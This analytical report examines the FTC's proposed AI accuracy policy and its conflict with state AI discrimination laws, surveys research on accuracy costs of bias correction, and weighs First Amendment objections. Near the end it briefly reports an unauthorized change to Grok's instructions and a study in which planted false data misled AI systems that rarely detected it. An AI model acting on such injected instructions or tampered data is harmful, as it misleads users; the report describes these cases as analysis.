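The firms differ on disclosure. Steptoe presents a clear and persistent notice as "at least one pathway" to satisfying both the FTC and Colorado. Spencer Fane only tells companies to consider whether disclosure can satisfy both, and expects the courts to resolve the preemption question. Disclosure works for dropping the hockey points and probably for retraining, but not for the lower cut-off, which Title VII forbids with or without a notice. Advice that covers only the FTC and Colorado can leave out this prohibition.

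The firms also disagree about who is at risk. Arnold & Porter addresses its advice on output changes to developers, while Spencer Fane thinks the FTC's position could extend to companies that rely on someone else's AI. The employer faces little risk from the FTC as long as it makes no claims of its own about the software. But it has good reason to ask the vendor what the software optimizes for, because it would have to defend the results under Title VII.

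The advice also differs on testing for bias. The warning in Consumer Finance Monitor could make a nervous company test less. But Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), published in June before the FTC's proposal, said the liability provisions might lead companies to keep the risk management and impact assessments that Colorado no longer requires. Ogletree also advises employers to keep analyzing their workforce data, because federal, state and private claims all remain possible after the EEOC's changes. Goodwin and Ogletree have the stronger case, because a company that never calculated the 0.6 would have no reason to look for the hockey points and would miss the one change that creates almost no legal risk.

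Ogletree recommends doing this analysis through lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege can protect it from disclosure to a claimant. That is hard to combine with the advice from Arnold & Porter and McDermott to keep records that explain each change, because a company can't easily show regulators a document to prove its good faith and then withhold it from a rejected applicant. One solution is to keep an ordinary technical record of what changed and why, which the company is prepared to show to anyone, and a separate legal assessment of whether the old version broke the law. The technical record still carries some risk, because a sentence such as "retrained to select more women" could help a man who sues under Title VII.

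BCLP advises clients to review their tools and disclosures so that the AI "does not generate false or misleading claims." This advice may be sensible, but it goes beyond the proposal, which exempts errors caused by technical limits.

Some of the advice also depended on when the FTC would finalize its statement. Spencer Fane assumed this would happen by late summer or fall. A vendor waiting for the final version to learn what an adequate notice looks like still has no answer, less than a month before Colorado's law takes effect.

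## How the FTC's reasoning applies to other states' laws

The vendor in the Denver example would probably sell the same software in Chicago and Los Angeles. The FTC's objection to § 6-1-1707 would matter far more if it also applied to Illinois and California laws, but the FTC has said little about whether it does.

### What the FTC says about other states

The proposed statement names only one state AI law, Colorado's, as the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law points out. The statement's other references to states are general. Arnold & Porter quotes a warning against a "balkanized or patchwork regulatory approach," and R Street's *Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, from a think tank that shares this worry, quotes a reference to "anti-innovation states' recent efforts." In its announcement, the FTC writes that "some state laws" impose a patchwork of rules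 on AI and gives Colorado's as its only example.

The FTC's sentence on preemption covers any state law that requires an AI company to deceive its customers, not only Colorado's. The FTC also does not limit its theory to chatbots. TechFreedom (2026) quotes a passage on the ability of AI systems to "make accurate predictions, correctly solve problems, or make good decisions," which also describes software for hiring and lending.

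The FTC did not respond when a Stateline reporter asked whether officials thought any state or city laws currently violated federal law (*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The Commerce Department's overdue review of "onerous" state AI laws could have supplied a list, but the department had still not published it by June 22, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

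Companies therefore have to apply the FTC's reasoning themselves. Illinois, Connecticut, Texas and California are useful test cases because each treats discrimination by software differently.

### Illinois

Illinois HB 3773 amended the state's Human Rights Act and took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *IL HB3773*, an employer commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and similar decisions. The employer also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class and must notify employees that it uses AI in these decisions.

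In commentary collected in SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, the law firm Mayer Brown reads "has the effect" in HB 3773 as covering disparate impact, whatever the employer intended. That is the natural reading, and it makes HB 3773 more explicit than SB 26-189, which leaves the question to older statutes. HB 3773 doesn't mention a business necessity defense like Title VII's, although Illinois courts might well infer one.

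A Chicago employer that used the vendor's software and interviewed 30% of the men but 18% of the women could therefore face a claim even if it did not mean to favor anyone. It would probably ask the vendor to narrow the gap or show that the scores are job-related. The FTC has this kind of pressure in mind, but HB 3773 makes employers liable, so the pressure reaches the vendor through its customers. If the vendor adjusts the scores at an employer's request, it has not deceived that employer, because the employer knows about the adjustment.

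The FTC's theory is stronger if the vendor sells one national version of its software. The vendor might adjust that version to keep its Illinois customers without telling its other customers, and an employer in Indiana would then get adjusted rankings it had not asked for. The vendor could avoid the problem by telling every customer about the adjustment or by making it a setting that each employer can turn on.

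The zip code rule comes closer than anything else in these four states' laws to dictating how a tool works. Suppose the software learned that applicants from a few nearby zip codes, where most people are white, stay in the job longer. An employer worried about the rule might ask the vendor to drop zip codes, and the software might then be slightly worse at predicting who will stay. But it would be easy to print "This software does not use zip codes" beside a ranking, and HB 3773 doesn't forbid that.

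HB 3773's notice would not satisfy the FTC because it goes to workers rather than to the employer that buys the software, and it has to say only that the employer uses AI. Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* (2026) notes that the statute does not specify the notice's form or content. In May, the Illinois Department of Human Rights proposed rules to specify both, but it temporarily withdrew them before a hearing set for June 10, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). The statutory duties remain in force.

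### Connecticut

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, passed in 2026, also regulates chatbots and protects whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced AI. According to Arnold & Porter, it changes the state's employment discrimination law so that an employer can't defend itself by citing its use of an automated tool, and a court may treat proactive bias testing as a mitigating factor.

Neither change creates a new kind of discrimination claim. The older statute still determines whether an employer is liable for unintended disparate impact. It probably covers such claims, because Connecticut courts generally look to Title VII when they interpret it. As in Colorado, an employer can't use the software's role as an excuse, so it is liable to the same extent as if a manager had made the decision.

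The provision on testing matters more for the FTC's argument. A company that finds a gap between 30% and 18% and ignores it has created evidence against itself, so the provision gives companies some reason to fix what they find. It also gives them a reason to keep records, because they get credit only if they can show the court what they did. That makes concealment less attractive than the FTC assumes. But the court sees the records only after someone sues, and the vendor's other customers may never see them, so the vendor would still need to tell customers about any adjustment.

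### Texas

Texas HB 149, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. Arnold & Porter describes the law as a softened version of an earlier bill and reads it as requiring both intent and an adverse outcome.

The FTC has almost nothing to object to in HB 149, because the law gives the vendor no reason to change its software. The vendor would be liable for the gap in its rankings only if someone showed that it intended the gap. HB 149 might even discourage some adjustments. If the vendor set a lower cut-off for women, it would be deliberately treating applicants differently by sex, and a rejected man could ask the Texas attorney general to investigate.

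### California

California has two relevant sets of rules. Its privacy agency adopted the better-known set in 2025 under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions by January 1, 2027. They have to notify people before using an automated decision tool for a significant decision and, as Arnold & Porter notes, let them opt out, which Colorado does not require.

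These privacy rules do not make anyone liable for a disparate impact. If a job applicant opts out, the employer decides another way, and the software scores everyone else as before. The rules create one mild incentive to change the software. An employer can refuse opt-outs in hiring if it uses the software only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, the software works for that purpose, and it does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer that wants this exception may ask its vendor for proof of the last two conditions. But a vendor that made the software less accurate to narrow a disparity could fail the requirement that it work.

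An argument against opt-outs would also apply well beyond California. The ACLU lists Florida's and Alabama's privacy laws among those that let consumers opt out of automated processing.

California's Civil Rights Council issued the other set of rules, in force since October 2025. They apply the state's employment discrimination law, including its ban on unjustified disparate impact, to automated hiring systems. As in Connecticut, evidence of bias testing can help a company defend itself. The rules also cover agents that screen applicants for an employer, and software vendors can count as agents. These rules resemble what the FTC objects to in Colorado much more than the privacy rules do.

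### Which laws are most exposed

The table ranks the laws by how well they fit the FTC's argument, starting with the closest fit.

| Law | Liability for unintended disparate impact | Pressure on developers to alter outputs | Would disclosure remove the conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | Probably, for employers | Strong, but through customers | Yes |
| California civil rights rules | Yes | Strong, and direct if the vendor is an agent | Yes |
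| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Only under the older statute | Moderate | Yes |
| California privacy rules | No | Slight | Yes, if any conflict arises |
| Texas HB 149 | No | None, and may discourage some changes | No conflict to remove |

Illinois ranks first because its legislature wrote a ban on discriminatory effects specifically for AI and added a limit on one input. The order of the top two is debatable, because California's civil rights rules would rank first if the only criterion were the FTC's concern about pressure on developers. Connecticut ranks lower because it mostly leaves existing liability unchanged and rewards testing.

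None of these laws prevents a vendor from telling customers what it changed, so a high rank does not mean that Section 5 preempts the law. As in Denver, though, disclosure would not make an adjustment lawful if Title VII forbids it.

A vendor that sells nationally would presumably prefer one notice for every state. Arnold & Porter says it is unclear whether the FTC would accept a general statement that a system's outputs comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law. Such a statement would not tell an employer whether the vendor had changed the rankings. A plain sentence about the retraining, like the Denver vendor's, would tell the employer more and be true in every state. A similar sentence would also help when a vendor adjusts a system for foreign law, which the FTC cannot preempt.

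### Discrimination laws that never mention AI

State discrimination laws applied to hiring and lending software long before any legislature wrote about AI. In a joint comment, state attorneys general write that such laws have "consistently applied to new technologies" and that none has created the impossible conflicts the FTC describes (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026). The signers include the attorneys general of Massachusetts, Illinois, Connecticut and California, but not the attorney general of Texas.

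One of their examples is a 2025 settlement between Massachusetts and the student lender Earnest, which paid $2.5 million. The state alleged, among other things, that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by considering the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. Massachusetts relied on its general consumer protection law, Chapter 93A, which does not mention AI.

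The FTC's reasoning about Colorado also applies to this case. Chapter 93A exposed the lender to liability for a disparate impact, which pressured it to stop using the college default rate. If a lender quietly removed that input while advertising the most accurate decisions possible, the FTC could call this deception and argue that Section 5 preempts the state law that prompted the change. But the FTC would then be arguing that Section 5 displaces part of a law that bans unfair or deceptive practices in nearly the same words and directs Massachusetts courts to follow the FTC's interpretations.

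Texas's new AI law, HB 149, prohibits discrimination only when it is intentional, but the state's Labor Code, which governs employment discrimination generally, has a section on how to prove disparate impact. Under the FTC's reasoning, the older Labor Code is more open to challenge than HB 149.

The FTC would find it hard to justify limiting its argument to laws written for AI, because even if Colorado repealed § 6-1-1707, an employer would still be liable for any disparate impact that the Anti-Discrimination Act covers.

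The FTC could instead object to liability for disparate impact and accept bans on intentional discrimination. This distinction is easier to defend and fits the administration's wider policy, but it does not appear in Section 5. Bans on intentional discrimination can also change outputs. If married borrowers repaid more reliably, a lender that had to ignore marital status would make slightly worse predictions. Federal law has prohibited lenders from considering marital status since the 1970s, and hardly anyone would say that a lender deceives its customers by complying without notifying them.

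If pressure to suppress accuracy is enough to put a law in conflict with Section 5, even a duty to publish statistics could conflict with it. New York City's law on hiring software, which the ACLU cites as a law about transparency and auditing, requires employers to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and race and to publish a summary of the results. The law doesn't penalize a wide gap between groups, but an employer that has to publish one has an obvious reason to want it narrower, and that could count as pressure to suppress accuracy.

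The more state laws the FTC's reasoning would displace, the harder it is to argue that Congress intended to displace them. Title VII expressly leaves state discrimination laws in place unless they require or permit something Title VII forbids. That clause limits only the effect of Title VII, so it does not formally settle a claim under Section 5. But Congress wrote it in 1964, 26 years after it banned deceptive practices, and a judge would want to know why Congress expressly preserved state laws that, under the FTC's reasoning, Section 5 had already partly displaced.

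The FTC could avoid this result by saying that a state law conflicts with Section 5 only if it prevents a company from disclosing what it has done. Under that test, the older discrimination laws and the laws of Illinois, Connecticut, Texas and California would not conflict with Section 5, but neither would SB 26-189.

Until the FTC or a court clarifies which state laws the FTC's reasoning covers, companies may decide for themselves. The Lawyers' Committee expects the uncertainty to discourage compliance with long-standing civil rights laws, including bans on disparate impact. A company that failed to comply would be taking a serious risk, because HB 3773 already applies in Illinois and workers there can bring claims themselves.

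Legislatures may become more cautious too. Tyler Thompson, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told Stateline that the federal pressure would push states toward narrower subjects such as deepfakes, children's safety and companion chatbots. According to Arnold & Porter, some states had already pulled back, with Virginia's governor vetoing an AI bill in March 2025 and Utah narrowing its law the same year. Even with fewer new AI laws, the hiring vendor would still face pressure, because much of it comes from decades-old discrimination statutes.

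## Whether correcting for bias makes an AI system less accurate

The FTC objects to laws like Colorado's because it assumes that companies give up accuracy when they reduce a disparity. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that removing bias makes systems "more accurate, not less." Both claims are too general. In recent studies, the loss of accuracy ranges from nothing to about 16 percentage points, and some corrections improve accuracy. The effect depends largely on how a company makes the correction and what it counts as an accurate answer.

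### What counts as accurate

Some questions have an answer that anyone can look up, such as how many women sat in Congress in 1950, and an accurate chatbot gives the right number. But as ZwillGen points out, the company still has to decide what the chatbot does when it is unsure. Suppose it can reliably answer 80 of 100 questions and would guess right on 5 of the other 20. If it always guesses, it gives 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If it says it is unsure about those 20, it gives 80 right answers and no wrong ones. A company could defend either setting, but it could not defend training the chatbot to give a number the company knows is wrong.

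Lending and hiring tools make predictions about people. A lender can't look up whether a borrower will repay a loan over the next five years, and if it gives her a 90% chance and she defaults, its estimate wasn't necessarily wrong. It can judge its predictions only over many borrowers, and it has to choose a measure of accuracy. If 95 of 100 borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is right 95% of the time but identifies none of the defaults. A model that identifies four of the five defaults but wrongly flags nine people who would have repaid is right only 90% of the time, yet many lenders would prefer it. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

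Some questions have no agreed answer. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Einstein, while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. Napoleon would be an inaccurate answer because he was not American, but accuracy does not settle the choice between Einstein and Ford. A company that changed its chatbot's answer from one to the other would not make it less accurate. If a company consistently favored one political party on such questions, users could fairly complain of bias, but their complaint would be about neutrality, which is a different standard from accuracy.

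### When a tool predicts the wrong thing

The IAPP's Zweifel-Keegan notes that "accuracy" in the FTC's proposal could mean that a model reflects its training data or that it reflects reality. These meanings differ when a company cannot easily record what it cares about and trains the model on a substitute, called a proxy.

Suppose a hospital wants to find seriously ill patients and offer them extra care. It has two groups of 100 patients, A and B, and 20 in each group are seriously ill. The hospital has no simple record of illness, so it trains a tool to predict who will have high medical bills. All 20 ill patients in group A will have high bills, but only 10 of the 20 in group B will, because the other 10 struggle to get appointments. Nobody else will have high bills. The table shows how the tool performs if it predicts bills perfectly, and what happens after two corrections.

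| Version of the tool | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Right about bills | Right about illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 | 100% | 95% |
| Retrained to find illness | 20 | 20 | 95% | 100% |
| Original, plus 10 more from group B at random | 20 | 20 | 95% | About 91% |

The original tool scores perfectly when checked against bills but misses half of the ill patients in group B. Retraining it on illness lowers its measured accuracy if the hospital keeps checking it against bills, and raises it if the hospital checks it against illness. Adding people at random also gives the two groups equal numbers, but it makes the tool worse on both measures, because only about one of the ten extra patients is ill. The FTC's worry applies to adding people at random, but no one can tell from equal numbers alone whether a company did that or retrained its tool.

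Something similar happened in US health care with an algorithm that scored patients for a program of extra care by predicting their medical costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined its scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital, and found that it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients generated lower costs than equally sick white patients. At the score that automatically flagged a patient for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of flagged patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the excess illness among Black patients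 compared with white patients at the same score fell by 84%.

A company that tests a tool only against its own records could easily miss such a problem. In simulations for *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), predictions for one group still matched the recorded labels well as those labels became more biased, but drifted from the truth. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), even fairly weak bias in a disadvantaged group's labels can do so much damage that the group may be better off if the developer leaves its data out of training. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes earlier work in which accuracy and fairness rose together when researchers tested models against simulated fair labels.

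A company still can't justify an adjustment just by declaring its labels biased. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with medical records. A lender knows which of its borrowers repaid, so it has less reason to distrust its labels. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) reports a lending simulation in which training on unbiased labels left the disparities in place and reduced profit. Labels are harder to check in hiring, because managers' ratings of past employees may be biased and there is often no independent record of who did the job well. A vendor that says its correction brings scores closer to real ability should have evidence, such as later sales figures.

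### Why the loss is often small

Even with perfect labels, correcting for bias may reduce accuracy only slightly. The FTC is partly right, because if a tool already makes the best possible predictions from its data, no change can make it more accurate, and some will make it less so. But the size of the loss depends on whose results change.

According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025), reversing a model's best prediction for a person who has a probability p of repaying a loan adds |2p − 1| expected errors. A lender that reversed 100 close calls, where each applicant had a 51% chance of repaying, would therefore expect 2 extra errors. If each applicant had a 90% chance, it would expect 80.

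Dai and colleagues used this to find the smallest loss of accuracy needed to give two groups equal rates of favorable predictions on three standard datasets. Removing the gap completely lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on a German credit dataset and a health dataset, and by slightly more than 2 points on a dataset of adults' incomes. These figures are optimistic because the researchers considered every possible combination of predictions, including some that no ordinary training method would produce.

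Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained thousands of models on each of several public datasets about credit, employment and mortgages, changing only random details such as which records went into training. The gap between groups' selection rates often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. A company could train such models, so it could often pick a much fairer one with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was one type of model on the mortgage data, where choosing the smallest gap could reduce accuracy by about 5%. After about 60 models, further searching brought almost no improvement.

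Hays and colleagues warn that results in industry may differ. They trained their models on samples of 3,000 records, while lenders may have millions, and models trained on more data tend to resemble each other more. But some lenders already search this way. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of a target. Those lenders are evidently willing to accept a small loss in performance.

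A company with better data may be able to reduce bias without losing accuracy. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied property tax assessments using 26 million home sales. Assessors with little information tend to guess too close to the local average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax and owners of expensive homes too little. For each county, the study compared a model that used three facts about each property with one that used more. With the larger set of facts, accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. Adding public census data to existing assessments improved both in 229 of the 238 counties with significant changes.

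In that study, a fair system taxes owners in proportion to what their homes are worth, which is closer to accuracy than equal selection rates are. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs between fairness and accuracy are more common under other definitions, and could appear in counties whose assessments are already very good. They also describe a case in which greater accuracy makes a system less fair. Appeals can correct genuine errors in assessments, but mostly for richer owners. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

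ZwillGen's main example of a correction that improved accuracy is facial recognition. Early systems learned mostly from white men's faces and performed worse on everyone else, and developers improved them with more varied training images. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) partly supports this. It found that varying the training images improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets, but methods that penalized unfairness during training involved pronounced trade-offs.

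### When the loss is large

Narla found the largest losses in accuracy with a method that sets different cut-offs for different groups without changing the trained model. When three models predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, the method removed at least 96% of the racial gap in each model's predictions. Two of the models, which started at about 91% accuracy, lost 15.9 and 14.8 percentage points, while the third lost only 1 point. On health data, the losses ranged from 7.1 to 13.3 points.

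Part of this loss arose because the method also changed the models' objective, giving equal weight to errors about people who pass and people who fail, even though far more pass. Narla did not measure how much each change contributed.

Narla's results for consumer loans show that a correction can reduce a disparity between income groups and still make a model much less useful. One model originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. After the correction, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, although only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. A lender that relied on these predictions would refuse many people who would have repaid, including many with low incomes. If a vendor sold such a model as its most accurate and did not mention the correction, the FTC would have a good case.

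Correcting a tool that has little bias can also make it more biased. In three of the four tests where the original gap was under 5 percentage points, the method widened the gap.

More accurate predictions can also widen disparities. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that machine-learning credit scores were more accurate on average than traditional ones but produced larger racial disparities. A lender that returned to the older scores to narrow the gap would lose accuracy, as the FTC predicts.

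Correcting for bias can also hurt particular people even when overall accuracy barely changes. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) compared eight correction methods on the sort of tabular data that lenders and employers use. All eight narrowed the gap between groups by selecting more people from the disadvantaged group and fewer from the advantaged one. They also selected a smaller share of the qualified people in the advantaged group, so a qualified applicant could lose an interview.

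How much correcting for bias harms a language model depends on the technique. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) found that three ways of training a model to avoid biased answers hardly affected its general abilities, while directly editing the model reduced them. In *BiasGym* (2025), adjusting a model's internal activity did not lower its score on a general knowledge test, while switching off some of its components lowered it by about 3% on average. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested ten models and found that reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, often affected others, and that corrections occasionally did catastrophic damage to a model's command of language.

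The FTC is right that some corrections for bias reduce accuracy, but wrong to treat the loss as inevitable. In hiring, its best evidence concerns setting different cut-offs by race or sex, which Title VII prohibits. The lawful options, such as collecting better data or dropping an irrelevant input, usually reduce accuracy the least.

### Whether a neutral starting point exists

Several opponents of the proposal argue more broadly that the FTC wrongly assumes an AI system has a natural, truthful output that a company then distorts. ZwillGen describes AI development as "design choices (or 'steering') all the way down." Before any fine-tuning, a language model only continues text in the way its training data makes likely, so developers have to work to make it reliable. In their joint comment, the Massachusetts Attorney General and 20 other attorneys general add that companies shape outputs when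 they choose the data, train the model and update it after release. The Open Markets Institute's *FTC Should Protect Consumers. Not Shield AI Companies from State Oversight* also disputes that there is one objective standard of accuracy.

They are right about how companies build these systems, and this is a serious problem for the December 2025 order, which assumes that a system is truthful before it is corrected for bias. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law points out that bias is often a form of inaccuracy. It cites a study of an image generator that underrepresented some groups in certain jobs compared with labor statistics. Correcting those images would make them more accurate.

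However, a company can distort an answer even if the original was not neutral. No newspaper editor's choice of stories is neutral, but an editor who knowingly changes a date has still printed a falsehood. A regulator could also compare two versions of the same product. If a vendor's own tests show that an update predicts sales less well than the version it replaced, the FTC can say that accuracy fell without a theory of neutrality. ZwillGen accepts that developers can measure performance against a chosen standard, and relies on one when it says facial recognition improved. It suggests that the FTC ask what a company has claimed about its system and whether the company has evidence for the claim.

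Some of the opponents' other claims go too far. The attorneys general write that adjustments to comply with discrimination law do not reduce accuracy, but they offer no measurements, and Narla's results show that some adjustments could. The Lawyers' Committee argues that there may be little accuracy to lose, because AI systems cannot reliably forecast human behavior. AI systems' forecasts are often weak but better than chance. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the better of Narla's two consumer loan models would rate the defaulter as riskier about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

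### Chatbots that companies and governments have steered

There is stronger evidence for the FTC's general concern than the single news article it relied on. In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era and of Black and Asian American founding fathers. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where that was plainly wrong. Trump later cited similar images in Executive Order 14319. The Gemini images are a clear example of a company pursuing diversity at the expense of historical fact, although Google did not intend them.

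Steering can come from other political directions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Users could not have known this at first. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and has repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. China requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values," so DeepSeek is an example of a government pressing a company to change its chatbot's answers.

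These cases support the FTC's view that hidden steering happens and that users would want to know about it. They provide weaker support for its challenge to Colorado's law, because none involved a state discrimination law or a tool for deciding who gets a job or a loan.

FDD calls the proposal "an important step" but thinks the FTC has overlooked another source of distortion. Foreign governments publish large amounts of free propaganda online, and AI systems learn from it or cite it. FDD's own study found that American chatbots drew too heavily on state-aligned media when answering questions about international conflicts. FDD also cites a 2026 article in *Nature*, which found that chatbots described countries with little press freedom more favorably. In another study it cites, researchers planted false data for AI systems to analyze. The systems reached false conclusions in about half of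 450 trials and detected the tampering in only 6%.

FDD's evidence does not fit the FTC's theory well, because the theory concerns aims that companies deliberately build into their systems. A chatbot that repeats Russian propaganda because there is a lot of it online is not following an aim its maker built in, and a company that reduced the propaganda's influence would be adjusting the chatbot's outputs to make them more accurate. The evidence also supports the opponents' point that an unadjusted model is not neutral.

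FDD wants the FTC to treat hidden foreign influence as a material omission and to have companies label answers that rely heavily on hostile governments' media. It compares this to the FTC's existing guidance that people who endorse a product should disclose their connections to the seller. A company could add such a label fairly easily when its chatbot looks up and cites a web page, but labeling would be much harder when the influence comes from training data, because the company usually cannot trace an answer to particular documents.

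## Free speech objections to the proposal

The FTC's theory requires the government to decide when a company has shaped an AI system's answers in the wrong way. Many commenters object that the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech, bars it from making that decision. They argue that a chatbot's answers and the design choices behind them are protected speech, that the FTC penalizes some viewpoints more than others, and that its disclosure requirement forces companies to say things they do not believe.

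Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) compares the proposal to a rule for newspapers. A federal agency would announce that newspapers implicitly promise to report the truth and that readers rely on this promise, so any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim would have to change its coverage or print a prominent disclaimer. Hardly anyone would accept such a rule as ordinary consumer protection.

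Groups with different politics raise this objection, including the ACLU (2026) and two free-market organizations, the Cato Institute and ICLE. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, share the FTC's dislike of state AI laws but warn the agency against "algorithmic speech policing."

### Whether an AI system's answers are speech

The commenters rely most on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. But it also explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts in a feed. Texas wanted to correct feeds that it thought were skewed against conservatives, and the Court wrote that it is "no job for government" to "'un-bias' what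 it thinks biased."

The Court's discussion of bias applies closely to the FTC's proposal, because the FTC also objects to ideological slant in private companies' products. Its discussion of feeds applies less closely, because a feed arranges posts that people wrote, while a chatbot composes new text that nobody at the company has read. Justice Barrett asked in a concurrence whether a choice is still expressive if a company leaves it to a language model. Sayyed concludes from this that the status of AI is unsettled. ICLE cites the same concurrence for the rule that an activity must be "inherently expressive" to be protected, and thinks AI companies easily meet that test.

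ICLE has the better argument about the conduct that worries the FTC. The FTC exempts unplanned errors, which leaves deliberate decisions about how a model should treat a subject, the kind that most resemble an editor's.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to minors. It held that games are protected speech even though they are commercial products that respond to the player. Techdirt argues that language models are legally indistinguishable from games, and Purnell and Thierer add that games often promote political values without warning buyers.

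*Brown* is an answer to the claim that a chatbot is only a product, but the case was about California's attempt to restrict video games because of their content, not about false advertising. In 2006, the makers of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* settled FTC charges that they had failed to tell buyers about sexual content on the disc. No court ruled on those charges, but they show that the FTC can object to what a company tells buyers about a game without objecting to the game itself.

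Search engines are a closer match, since they also select what to show someone who asks a question. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), which ICLE cites, a federal court in New York dismissed a suit by democracy activists who accused Baidu, a Chinese search engine, of hiding their writings. The court found that Baidu's results reflected editorial judgment. However, other courts need not follow this trial court's decision, and the activists did not claim that Baidu had misled its users.

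The argument is much weaker for the tools that Colorado regulates. The ACLU distinguishes between using AI for expression, such as writing satire, and using it for conduct, such as steering a car or deciding whom to hire. It cites *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order against a newspaper that sorted its job advertisements into columns for men and women. The Court reasoned that hiring discrimination is illegal commercial activity and that the columns helped employers discriminate.

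The First Amendment would probably give a vendor that ranks job applicants little protection against either Colorado or the FTC. The vendor might argue that its scores are opinions, as some courts have said of search results. But the rankings help employers decide whom to hire, and courts have repeatedly upheld the federal law that regulates credit reports, which also convey information about people.

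### Whether the FTC favors some viewpoints

Courts are especially suspicious when the government restricts speech because of its viewpoint. The FTC's examples of ideological steering are all left-leaning. In Executive Order 14319, which preceded the order behind the proposal, Trump listed ideas he did not want in federal AI systems, including critical race theory and "systemic racism." Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF accept that the government may apply such preferences to the AI it buys, but say it may not apply them to the AI that companies sell to everyone else.

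The FTC could reduce this problem by rewriting the proposal. Sayyed suggests a rule that covers any undisclosed aim, whatever its politics, if the FTC has evidence that consumers expected something else and that the difference matters to them. The three digital rights groups would reject even a neutral rule, because the FTC would still have to examine what a system said to decide whether it was accurate. They also fear that such a rule would stop companies from building models with a point of view. That fear is overstated, since the FTC would let a company sell a conservative or progressive chatbot if it disclosed the slant.

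The Cato Institute argues that because Americans disagree about immigration, gun rights, gender and much else, any answer on these subjects will seem slanted to many users, and FTC commissioners would have to choose whose expectations count. Cato also points out that the FTC made a similar argument in February 2026, when it warned Apple that its selection of stories for Apple News might deceive users. That warning makes the comparison with newspapers more plausible.

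Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF also call the proposal a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that takes effect before anyone speaks. They cite *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). In that case, a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A distributor stopped selling the listed books, and the Supreme Court held the system unconstitutional.

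Under *Bantam Books*, the government can violate the First Amendment without issuing a binding order. But Rhode Island named particular books and pressured particular distributors, while the FTC in its proposal does not tell any company to withdraw or change a product. A warning to one company about its chatbot would fit the precedent better.

### Whether the disclosures are compelled speech

A company can avoid liability under the proposal by disclosing its aims, but the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. These limits are looser for advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose those costs because the information was "purely factual and uncontroversial"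 and would help prevent deception.

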